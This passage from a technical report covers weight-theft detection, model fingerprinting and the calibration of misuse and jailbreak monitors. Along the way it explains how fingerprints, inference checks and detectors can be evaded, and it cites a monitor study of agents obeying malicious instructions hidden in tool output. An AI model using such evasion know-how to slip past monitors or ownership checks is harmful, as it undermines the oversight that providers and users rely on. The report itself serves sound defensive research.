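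The companion study's version of the check, Token-DiFR, averages the gap between the expected and actual token over many positions. It distinguished a model with weights cut to 4 bits from the proper version almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing some intermediate results less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Customers need the model's weights to run the test, so they can use it to check a company that serves an open model but not one that serves a closed model.

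This gives a provider a reason to run the check even if nobody tries to steal its weights. It also means many alerts will have nothing to do with theft. A mismatch does not show whether the cause is an intruder, a bug or a planned software update, and an update can change the mismatch rate of honest systems enough to require recalibration. Deciding what counts as a fault also takes judgement. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used software package differed from the reference about as much as a deliberate cut in precision, so the researchers left it out of their main set of honest systems.

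### Fingerprints and proofs

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check based on the model's internal states. The server sends a compact fingerprint of these states with each reply, and a verifier with the same model recalculates it. Karvonen and colleagues developed a similar method, Activation-DiFR, which needs 25% to 75% less data than existing fingerprints and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. Fingerprints do not require a shared seed.

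These fingerprints can't detect smuggling, however. A matching fingerprint shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. An intruder could write any text, run it through the real model and send the matching fingerprint. Token-DiFR detects this because it checks each token against the seed, and it adds no work for the server.

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier confirm a calculation without repeating it or having the weights, so the owner would not need to guard a second copy of them. If the proof covers every rounding step and the choice of token, a thief cannot disguise smuggled data as noise in the outputs.

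The usual objection is that the method is too slow. Rinberg and colleagues say it takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model with a system called zkLLM, and an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. These figures look far too high. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token on a model of the same size, or about 0.4 seconds per token. The two zkLLM figures agree if the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens at once. In that case, the 18-day estimate counts the same work about 2,000 times.

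Newer systems are faster. *Sable* takes 15 to 24 milliseconds per token on a 32-billion-parameter model, or 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. Part of the gain comes from a newer chip, and unlike zkLLM, Sable does not hide the weights from whoever reads the proof. At that speed, proving a random sample of replies seems practical, but proving every reply would still take a lot of compute.

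A server can also save work by proving only part of each calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reveals only the values along a path through the network. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide the calculation into chunks and make the server commit to the values between them before it learns which chunks it must prove. For one run of Llama-2-70B, the server proved 5 of 163 chunks in 21 minutes, and a verifier without the weights checked the proof in 46 seconds.

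Two of the five chunks are always the first and last, so only three come from the other 161. If one of those 161 is false, a single check has a 1.9% chance of catching it, and it takes 37 independent checks to reach 50%. The proof applies to a version of the model that does its arithmetic in whole numbers. In tests on the smaller TinyLlama, that version picked the same most likely token as the ordinary one only about 85% of the time. To check its service with such a proof, a provider would have to serve customers the whole-number version.

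## Recognising a stolen model from its answers

If weights are stolen despite the alarms, the owner may later find a service that seems to run the model. To check, the owner needs a model fingerprint, a distinctive response or statistical trait that shows whether the suspect model derives from the owner's. The test works only if the owner can find the service and send it questions.

### What the owner can see and what to look for

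The choice of test depends on how much access the owner has.

| Access | Typical situation | What the owner can test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The suspect runs a chat service | Replies to secret questions, patterns in the text |
| Answers with probabilities | The service also reports how likely the model found each token | What the model has memorised |
| Full weights | The suspect has published the model or handed it over | The model's internal states |

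Some fingerprints are traits that ordinary training leaves in a model. They don't reduce the model's quality, and an owner can use them to identify a model that is already in circulation. Other owners implant question-and-answer pairs by training the model to give planned answers to secret questions. A statistical mark, like the watermarks that can expose distillation, can be detected only across many ordinary answers. Owners have to add pairs and marks before the theft.

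### Implanting and checking one pair

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a Microsoft method that uses ten secret questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".

The owner first writes the questions. Each is either a string of ten random tokens or a sensible question that almost nobody would ask, such as this invented one, "How many lanterns hang in the north hall of the Verrin lighthouse?"

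A standard hash function then determines the answer. The owner hashes the lighthouse question together with the full set of questions and answers, and reads the last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255. If the byte is 143, the planned answer is number 143 on the list. Changing any of the ten questions changes the hashes for all of them.

Next, the owner fine-tunes the model on many copies of the pair. Some copies have random tokens before and after the question. Others come with a system prompt that demands a certain style, such as talking like a pirate, because a thief's service will probably have a system prompt of its own. The training data also includes ordinary questions with the original model's answers. Training reduces

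L = L(pair) + λ L(drift),

where L(pair) falls as the planned answer becomes more likely, and L(drift) measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour on the ordinary questions. The researchers set λ to 1 and stopped once every planned answer had a probability of at least 90%.

To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the lighthouse question through the public service. If the reply begins with the planned answer, the pair matches.

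Training with varied system prompts kept the probability of the planned answers above 99% for random-token questions and at an average of 82.8% for sensible questions. When training didn't include varied system prompts, some prompts reduced that probability to zero.

### Five criteria

A fingerprint should be effective, meaning it shows up reliably in an unaltered copy, and harmless, meaning it leaves the model's ordinary performance intact. It should be unique, so unrelated models do not show it, and robust, so it survives changes to the model. It should also be inconspicuous, so a thief finds it hard to spot and filter out.

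It is hard to make fingerprint questions both unique and similar to customers' messages. Questions made of random tokens are close to unique, but a filter can detect and refuse them because they have high perplexity, meaning a language model assigns the text a low probability. Ordinary phrases pass the filter but may set off the planned answer by accident. *Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which natural-language fingerprints were set off wrongly about 60% of the time when they appeared at the end of a sentence.

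Cui and colleagues mix languages to make sentences that few customers would write but that contain only real words. They take a sentence in one of 12 languages, including Bengali, Thai and Polish, replace some nouns with words from another language, and borrow grammar from a third. The mixed sentences had an average perplexity of 96, compared with 89 for ordinary instructions and 1,302 for garbled questions. When a mixed sentence was placed inside a normal question, it never set off an answer by accident in tests, and language-identification software flagged it only slightly more often than natural text.

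They wrote 132 such pairs into each model by editing a few layers directly. The edit did little harm, lowering the average score on a general knowledge test from 72.5% to 72.3%.

### How many matches are enough

An unrelated model can match by luck, so verification is a statistical test. Suppose the owner asks 20 independent questions, an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each, and the owner makes an accusation after three matches. The probability of a false accusation is

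1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ − 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. If a single match were enough, the owner would accuse 18% of unrelated models.

A genuine copy that retains 60% of its fingerprints would match 12 questions on average. The table shows how quickly the test weakens when a copy retains less.

| Chance of matching each question | Chance of at least three matches in 20 |
|---|---|
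| 60% | More than 99.999% |
| 30% | 96% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

The 10% row could describe either a badly damaged copy or a model that resembles the owner's for legitimate reasons, so no threshold can separate the two. For example, a competitor may have built its model on the same open base model or trained it on much of the same text.

Matches from related models are also not independent, because one shared cause can produce several at once. In an extreme case, all 20 planned answers might depend on a single quirk that 1% of models have. The chance of a false accusation would then be 1%, ten times the calculated figure. Owners should try their questions on many other models, especially close relatives, and drop any that those models answer as planned.

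Testing many suspects also raises the chance of a false accusation. An owner who checks 1,000 unrelated services at a 0.1% false-positive rate can expect one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that corrects for the number of comparisons and includes control models unrelated to the suspect. If the suspect's answers resemble a control model's more than those of any candidate parent, the test does not flag the suspect.

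Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, set the threshold for a statistical mark with the help of control models. They train a model to organise the last sentence of its answers to maths questions in certain ways, whatever the wording. From unmarked models, they estimate that at most 2.95% of answers fit one of these structures by accident. For 100 questions and a false-accusation rate of at most 0.1%, their formula gives

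100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5,

which they round up to 22. An exact calculation for independent answers would allow a threshold of about 10, so theirs leaves some room for answers that are not quite independent. The mark exceeded the threshold in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, and none of the three unmarked models did.

An owner can avoid much of the confusion between stolen and related models by testing for the random order in which its own model saw the training data. Developers usually shuffle that data, and a model tends to remember best what it saw last. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether how well a suspect model remembers the data follows the owner's order. A competitor who trained separately on the same documents would have used a different order. Because the owner's order is random, the owner can calculate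 exactly how often the pattern would appear by chance. The test needs no implanted fingerprint, but it requires a lot of text from the suspect model. An outside expert also needs at least part of the training order to check the result, and many developers would rather not disclose it.

### What survives changes to the model

A thief may fine-tune the stolen model, store its weights at lower precision (quantisation), remove some of them (pruning) or merge it with another model. Cui and colleagues measured the share of their mixed-language pairs that still worked after such changes.

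| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 87.8% | 88.2% | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuning on maths | 93.8% | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 8-bit weights | 95.2% | 91.6% | 81.5% |
| 4-bit weights | 94.7% | 87.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% of weights removed | 68.1% | 60.1% | 52.4% |
| 40% of weights removed | 17.0% | 18.5% | 9.2% |

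An owner could still identify a stolen model from the results in the last row, which the researchers describe as a collapse. A 9.2% match rate on 132 pairs gives about 12 matches. If unrelated models match on 1% of the questions, a threshold of seven matches would keep the false-accusation rate below 0.1%. The comparison with rival methods is less reliable, because the paper gives the same seven success rates, to two decimal places, for one rival method on two different models.

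Studies disagree on how well the Chain & Hash fingerprint survives fine-tuning. Russinovich and colleagues tested four models with up to 13 billion parameters. Storing the weights in 8 bits reduced the probability of the planned answers by less than 2.5%. After fine-tuning, they still found two matches among the ten questions, which is their threshold for ownership. Other teams found that fine-tuning often removed the fingerprint. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) fine-tuned four models on each of three common datasets and got no matches. Sun and colleagues found that the fingerprint survived fine-tuning on two of four datasets.

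The teams counted success differently and may also have implanted the pairs differently. Russinovich and colleagues report how many times an owner must ask the whole set to have a 99% chance of two matches. This was usually a handful, but 270 in the worst case. They cautiously estimate that an unrelated model matches a question once in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, asking the set once would falsely accuse an unrelated model about 4.5 times in 100,000. If every attempt is an independent draw, an unrelated model asked the whole set 270 times would be falsely accused about 72% of the time. Repetition is much safer with random-token questions, which unmarked models matched far less often.

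Error correction lets a tester tolerate damaged answers without repeating the questions. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) spreads a 64-bit identity over 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers. A secret list sets which answer stands for 0 and which for 1. About half the questions need no training, because the model already gives the required answer.

The owner collects the bits in 24 groups of eight. If e groups contain an error and r are unreadable, the software recovers the identity whenever

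2e + r ≤ 16.

The method can therefore tolerate eight wrong groups or 16 unreadable ones. In one test, the model answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, but recovery failed because the 18 or so wrong answers were spread over too many groups. With better settings, the method recovered the identity from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after every change tested, including fine-tuning, merging, quantisation and pruning of up to 20%.

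Statistical marks can also last well, but here too the results vary between research groups. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) marks the model's word choice only in answers on one subject or in one language, leaving other answers unchanged. The paper reports that this fingerprint survived everything the researchers tried, but when Sun and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-3B, it failed under three of four system prompts.

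### EverTracer and memorised text

An owner who can see a suspect model's output probabilities doesn't need a planned answer. Xu, Han and Xing fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 ordinary news texts, then tested whether a suspect model had memorised the texts.

A model that has memorised a text finds the exact wording more likely than near-copies of it. For each text x, EverTracer makes variants by replacing 30% of the tokens with similar ones, and calculates

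D(x) = log p(x) − average log p(variants),

where p is the probability that the suspect gives to the text. Some texts score high because they contain common phrases. To correct for this, the software subtracts the value of D(x) from a reference model, which the owner trained on similar texts but not on these 100. (The paper prints D with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit its rule that a high score indicates memorisation.) On Llama 2, the correction raised detection after fine-tuning from between 12% and 16% of the texts to between 76% and 79%.

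The table gives the share of the 100 texts that the method recognised after further fine-tuning, at a threshold that 5% of similar texts outside the fingerprint also passed. These fingerprints came from XSum, a collection of news articles.

| Model | Alpaca, 52,000 examples | ShareGPT, 6,000 | Dolly, 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 94% | 94% |
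| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 96% | 91% |

Fingerprints from a different news collection were recognised less often, at rates between 18% and 90%. In pruned copies of Llama 2, the rate ranged from 13% to 72%, depending on the pruning method. Merging reduced recognition only slightly, even when the stolen model made up only a tenth of the mixture.

Even a low pass rate can still be evidence that a model was stolen. An innocent model should pass about 5 of the 100 texts, and if the texts are independent, the chance that it would pass 15 or more is about 1 in 7,000. A simpler defence for a thief is to run a service that doesn't report probabilities.

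In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea for a service that returns only answers. They marked models by training them on more than 300 invented texts about two families. To test a suspect model, they gave it the first half of each text and compared its continuation with the original. The score is the probability that one of the invented texts gets a closer continuation than an unrelated text, so 50% is chance. After fine-tuning, marked models scored between 62% and 100%. An unmarked model scored 55%, so the 62% result is weak evidence.

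### Comparing the models directly

If the suspect's weights are available, the owner can compare how the two models process the same text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, feed 200 statements to both models and record the internal states at one layer. For each model, they make a 200-by-200 table of how similar every pair of statements looks to it. They then measure how closely the tables agree:

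CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y)).

X and Y are the recorded states, and HSIC measures how much two tables vary together. A score of 1 means the tables have the same pattern. A table's size depends only on the number of statements, so REEF can compare a model with a smaller, pruned version. Rearranging a model's internal features without changing its behaviour defeats some direct comparisons of weights but leaves the table unchanged.

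Models derived from Llama 2 7B had an average similarity of 0.96 to the original, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. One descendant still scored 0.996 after fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens, about a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 originally. Similarity also remained high after pruning of up to 90%, which severely damages a model. A merged model was harder to judge, because two of its three parents scored only 0.62 and 0.67.

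REEF can separate a model's descendants from unrelated models by a wide margin and still confuse close relatives. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) repeated the test on 22 suspect models, with other members of the same model families among the candidate parents. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 suspects and in the top three for 21. It is better at identifying the right family than the right model, and an accusation of theft may depend on identifying the right model.

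### Attackers who know the method

Any developer might make most of the changes above for ordinary reasons. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) instead describes attacks adapted to the weaknesses of ten published fingerprinting schemes. The attacks defeated all ten.

Some later schemes hold up better, mainly because part of the fingerprint stays secret. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) gave an attacker half of the secret questions. Fine-tuning eventually erased the planned answers to those questions, but in the strongest version of the scheme, the model still gave at least 80% of the planned answers to the rest. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared models' internal states and tested this method against an attacker who knew the entire procedure except the owner's private test questions.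 The attacker could make the models look completely different on substitute questions, but this had only a limited effect on the private ones. On one of the two models, a stronger attack damaged performance and gained little.

The schemes' own developers produced these results, and outside attackers have not had long to try to break the schemes. Sun and colleagues' mark passed all 57 of their tests, but they still list adaptive removal as an unsolved problem.

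Each check also reveals some of the secret questions to the suspect's operator, who can log them and train the model to answer differently. An owner should implant many more question-answer pairs than one test needs, and retire those it has used.

### What a match can support

A dishonest claimant could fake a fingerprint after the fact by asking somebody else's model 192 two-answer questions, recording the replies, and inventing a secret list that turns them into the claimant's own name. Hong and colleagues point out that error correction doesn't prevent this, so their protocol requires the owner to commit to the identity and the secret list before releasing the model. The owner sends a hash of both, which reveals neither, to a trusted timestamping service. In a dispute, the owner discloses the identity and list, and anyone can check that they produce the timestamped hash.

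Chain & Hash makes forgery harder, since the claimant can't choose the answers freely. Russinovich and colleagues calculate that the chance of guessing all k answers correctly is at most (1/256)ᵏ, but a claim of ownership needs only two matches out of ten. If a model already tends to answer the claimant's questions with phrases from the list, a set of ten questions has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of producing two matches. A claimant who can try thousands of sets in private will find one that works, so the hash also needs a timestamp.

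Dates also help if a thief adds a second fingerprint to a stolen model and claims to have built the model. The thief's copy will then contain both fingerprints, but the original will contain only the owner's. Russinovich and colleagues propose settling disputes by testing the earliest published version. If the owner has never published the model, an independent expert would need access to a dated copy.

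A match that passes these checks is good evidence that the suspect model descends from the owner's. It does not show whether the two have identical weights or who took them. The operator may hold a valid licence, or may have bought the model from someone else without knowing its history. Some statistical marks also carry over to models trained on answers from the owner's model, so a match on one of those could mean distillation. To show theft, the owner would also need evidence such as access logs.

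Finding no match proves much less. The thief may have damaged the fingerprint or put a filter in front of the model, or the owner may have asked too few questions.

### Copies that nobody can question

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2024 that came to light because the copies were public. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a large model called miqu to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model. An employee of a business partner with early access had leaked it.

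Later that year, a team released Llama3-V, derived from the open model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without giving proper credit. After other developers publicly examined Llama3-V, the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model. The team had breached licence terms but had not stolen secret weights. The survey mentions no implanted fingerprint in either case.

In both cases, anyone could download the model and examine it. But a thief who wants the model for private use has no reason to publish it or offer it as a service. A criminal group could run it on rented machines, and an intelligence agency could keep it on a closed network for its own analysts. Unless a beacon in the model file happens to reach the owner, the owner has no suspect model to test, so even a fingerprint that survived every change to the model would be of no use.

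## Setting alert thresholds that reviewers can keep up with

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, a model owner who checks 1,000 services for a stolen copy can expect to falsely accuse about one of them. A chat provider that screens 10 million conversations a day at the same rate can expect about 10,000 false alarms a day, which reviewers have to read.

Lowering the alert threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless conversations for review, which can easily take up nearly all of reviewers' time.

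### Axelsson's calculation

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates how accurate an intrusion detector would have to be at a small site with a few dozen computers. It assumes that the computers produce a million log records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. It also assumes that a single security officer, who probably has other duties, reads the alerts.

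Bayes' theorem gives the precision, which is the chance that an alert is real:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

Here b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. At Axelsson's site, b is 2 in 100,000.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if recall is 100% | Precision if recall is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
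| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. Axelsson concluded that a detector needed a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000 to be useful at the site he considered. He reviewed published tests of detectors from the 1990s, and several had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher.

Suppose that 100 of a large chat service's 10 million daily conversations are harmful, and that a classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. A reviewer would read around 111 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

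### Adding a second check

The provider can run a slower, more accurate model on everything the classifier flags. Suppose this model has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by the slower model too | 86 | 100 | 46% |

The provider loses about four real alerts and gets rid of 9,900 false ones. But the table assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently, so the slower model flags 1% of the classifier's false alarms, the same share as for harmless conversations in general. A harmless conversation that misled the classifier, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, could mislead the slower model for the same reason. If the slower model flags 20% of the classifier's false alarms, reviewers get 2,000 of them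 and precision falls to 4%, and if it flags all of them, the extra check removes none.

The slower model discards fewer real alerts if the two detectors miss the same harmful conversations. If it would overlook only conversations that the classifier has already missed, reviewers get 90 real alerts instead of 86. The slower model can't recover the ten that the classifier never passed on, however good it is.

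The provider should therefore test the slower model on conversations that the classifier has flagged, because results on ordinary traffic will probably overstate how well the model does on flagged conversations. Combining detectors that work differently also helps. The probe and language model in the Gemini cascade, for example, made partly different mistakes.

### Working back from the reviewers' time

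Providers can avoid an unmanageable queue by starting with the number of alerts their staff can read. Suppose five reviewers can each examine 40 conversations a day with proper care, for a total capacity C of 200. With N conversations a day, H of them harmful, the highest false-positive rate they can cope with is

f = (C − rH) / (N − H).

For the two detectors together, r is 0.855, so f is (200 − 85.5)/9,999,900, or about 1 in 87,000. If the detectors' errors are independent, their combined false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000, just below f. The system would then produce an average of about 186 alerts a day, but if alerts arrive independently, the number would exceed 200 about one day in seven. The provider also has to guess H. If there were 1,000 harmful conversations a day, the true alerts alone would be more than four times what the reviewers can handle.

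Next, the provider runs the detectors on harmless conversations and looks for the threshold that only 1 in 87,000 of them exceeds. This takes a lot of data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent harmless examples needed to set a threshold at all:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α),

where α is the allowed false-positive rate and δ is the accepted risk that the true rate is higher. With δ at 5%, a 5% false-positive rate needs 59 examples, but a rate of 1 in 87,000 needs about 260,000.

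A random sample of that size from live traffic would contain two or three harmful conversations, probably with some of the highest scores. Leaving them in the sample would raise the threshold and make the detector miss similar conversations later. Staff should read the highest-scoring conversations and remove any that are harmful, but they don't need to read all 260,000.

The provider then measures recall on known attacks at the chosen threshold. If recall is too low, the provider needs a better detector, more reviewers or a better way of organising the alerts, because lowering the threshold would overload the reviewers again.

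A provider can set separate thresholds on the same score for logging, alerting and blocking. It might log conversations at a threshold that 1 in 1,000 harmless ones exceed, alert a reviewer at 1 in 100,000, and automatically suspend the account at 1 in a million. With 10 million harmless conversations a day, that would mean 10,000 log entries, 100 alerts and 10 wrongful suspensions daily.

Blocking doesn't always need the strictest threshold, because refusing a single reply takes none of the reviewers' time and disrupts an honest customer much less than a suspension. In its shadow deployment, Anthropic's classifier system would have refused 0.05% of exchanges. At 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 5,000 refusals, 25 times as many as the five reviewers could read.

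### Several checks on one conversation

The calculation above uses a false-positive rate per conversation. If a classifier checks a conversation after every turn, each check is another chance of a false alarm. With n independent checks and a false-positive rate p per check, the rate for the whole conversation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check becomes about 2% over 20 turns, which would raise false alarms from 10,000 a day to nearly 200,000. In practice, the checks cover much of the same text, so their errors overlap and the true figure is between the two.

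Gao tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a false alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the monitor. One monitor ranked the attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that included a harmful attempt.

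In Gao's tests, monitor thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on new tasks. Gao calculated that, for one monitor, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the new tasks resembled the calibration tasks. In a separate test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few to set a threshold for even a 10% false alarm rate, and reported no detection rate. That is better than using a threshold nobody can justify, but a provider in the same position would have no working alarm.

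### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested it on phishing and spam email. They first scored 2,000 emails known to be harmless. For each new email, they counted how many of those had a score at least as high, k, and calculated

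p = (1 + k) / (n + 1),

where n is 2,000. If nine harmless emails score at least as high as the new one, p is 10/2,001, or about 0.005. This doesn't mean that the email has a 0.5% chance of being harmless. It means that the email looks more suspicious than nearly all the harmless ones in the sample.

If a new email is harmless and comes from the same mix of traffic, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. It will therefore have a p of 1% or less at most 1% of the time. Bista and colleagues use this to choose what happens to each email:

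- p above 0.10: the system clears it automatically
- p above 0.01 and up to 0.10: an analyst reviews it
- p above 0.005 and up to 0.01: a specialist reviews it
- p of 0.005 or less: the system blocks it, in a way that staff can reverse.

At most 10% of harmless emails should need any attention, and at most 0.5% should be blocked. For a busy service, a 10% limit is far too loose. A tighter limit needs more data, because an email's score, p, can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples. With 2,000 examples, the lowest possible score is about 1 in 2,000, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 examples.

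Gao's formula requires about three times as many calibration examples as the conformal method because it gives 95% confidence in the particular threshold chosen. The conformal limit holds only on average across the calibration sets the provider might have drawn. With 100 examples, one detector's false-positive rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points between sets. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 examples.

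One study compared conformal calibration with the usual method of choosing a threshold on a validation set, with a target of 1% false positives. The detectors were BERT, a small language model trained for the task, and two older general models.

| Detector | False positives, usual method | Recall | False positives, conformal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
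| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Conformal calibration kept all three detectors within the false-positive target, but GPT-4o missed nearly half of the bad emails because it used only ten different scores. Many emails had the same score, so no threshold could separate them. The next threshold down would have caught 88.7% of bad emails but flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Averaging three randomised runs gave 105 different scores, which let GPT-4o catch 73.2% of bad emails while flagging 0.5% of harmless ones, at three times the cost.

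*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to monitor conversations as they happen. A separate model scores how safe the conversation looks after each turn, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. The method counts at most one false alarm per conversation, which accounts for the repeated checks. With 999 safe conversations and a 1% target, it picks the most sensitive threshold that flags no more than nine of them.

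The method kept false alarms under control on two collections of harmful and harmless exchanges. It caught nearly all the harmful exchanges when the scoring model was trained on similar data, but fewer than 80% of red-team conversations when the scores came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. Calibration can limit how often a detector flags harmless traffic, but it can't improve the detector's ability to recognise attacks.

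### A threshold of 0.7

Software for developers often comes with a suggested threshold. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a guardrail that uses a language model to score its confidence, from 0 to 1, that a conversation contains a jailbreak attempt. The guide recommends starting at 0.7, raising the threshold to between 0.8 and 0.9 if there are too many false positives, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts.

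OpenAI tested the guardrail on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks and half harmless. At 90% recall, the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, had a precision of 96.8%, which works out to a false-positive rate of about 3%. On the example service, where only one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the same detector would produce about 300,000 false alarms a day along with 90 real alerts.

Raising the threshold might not help. When OpenAI limited the default model to 1% false positives, it caught no attacks. The model probably gave its highest score to too many harmless conversations, the same problem GPT-4o had in the email test. If more than 1% of harmless conversations get that score, the only way to meet the limit is to flag nothing. The larger GPT-4.1 caught every attack at the same limit, but typically took three seconds instead of one and a half. This result may overstate its accuracy,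 because GPT-4.1 also wrote the harmless test conversations and could have recognized its own style.

A threshold of 0.7 is a reasonable starting point for an experiment, but developers can only learn how many alerts it will produce by running the guardrail on their own service's traffic.

### When the traffic changes

Every calibration method described here assumes that future harmless traffic will resemble the calibration sample. To test what happens when it doesn't, Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on harmless emails from the energy company Enron, then ran it on harmless emails from another collection. The false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the target.

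If the old and new traffic differ by at most ε in the probability of any event, a threshold calibrated to a false-positive rate of at most α on the old traffic will have a rate of at most α + ε on the new traffic. When α is 1% and ε is 0.1%, that limit is only 1.1%. When α is 1 in 100,000, the same small change could in the worst case raise the number of false alarms on the example service from 100 a day to about 10,100. An exam season or a new feature might change the traffic that much, so the provider has to keep counting false alarms after launch and recalibrate when the number drifts.

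Attacks change too, and conformal calibration does not protect against that. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured the effect with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Most of the jailbreaks came from an archived website where users voted on which ones worked. Piet and colleagues simulated each day's attacks by drawing from 76 jailbreaks according to their votes and pairing them with harmful requests from other datasets, but they used real harmless prompts. The 5.5% is therefore an estimate of how a simple detector's performance would have changed in 2023, when people wrote most jailbreaks by hand and others copied them.

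Retraining solved most of the problem. The table gives recall over the nine months at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Detector | Recall |
|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.7% |

In the last row, the detector labelled each week's prompts itself, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels without checking them. This worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise nearly all of this week's. It worked less well when the detector started with only a week of human labels. That version could not reach a 0.1% false-positive rate, and at 0.3% its recall was 97.3%.

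Retraining a detector on its own unchecked labels could fail badly on a real service. About one prompt in six in this dataset was a jailbreak, so nearly everything the detector labelled as a jailbreak was one. Harmful conversations are much rarer in the example service, so a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 111 harmless conversations for every harmful one it catches. Training on those labels would mostly teach it to repeat its false alarms, so reviewers would have to check the flagged conversations first.

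Retraining also did not prepare the detector for a new kind of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated techniques that were not in the dataset, and it caught 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. They also built a slower check for prompts that get a harmful answer. It keeps the wording around the request, swaps in ten other harmful requests, and counts how many kinds of harmful answer come back. This check caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. Its 1% false-positive rate is too high for alerts on a large service, but an analyst could read a sample of its results to find new attacks for the training set.

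### Fewer alerts at the same threshold

Raising a single threshold for everything cuts the number of alerts but also discards weak evidence of serious misuse. There are several ways to reduce reviewers' work without losing that evidence.

**Merging duplicates.** One customer's overnight job may set off the same alert 50 times, but a reviewer needs to look at it only once. If the 186 daily alerts came from 90 accounts, grouping them by account would leave reviewers with 90 cases to open. The software should reopen a dismissed case when a more serious alert arrives, or reviewers could miss a new attack.

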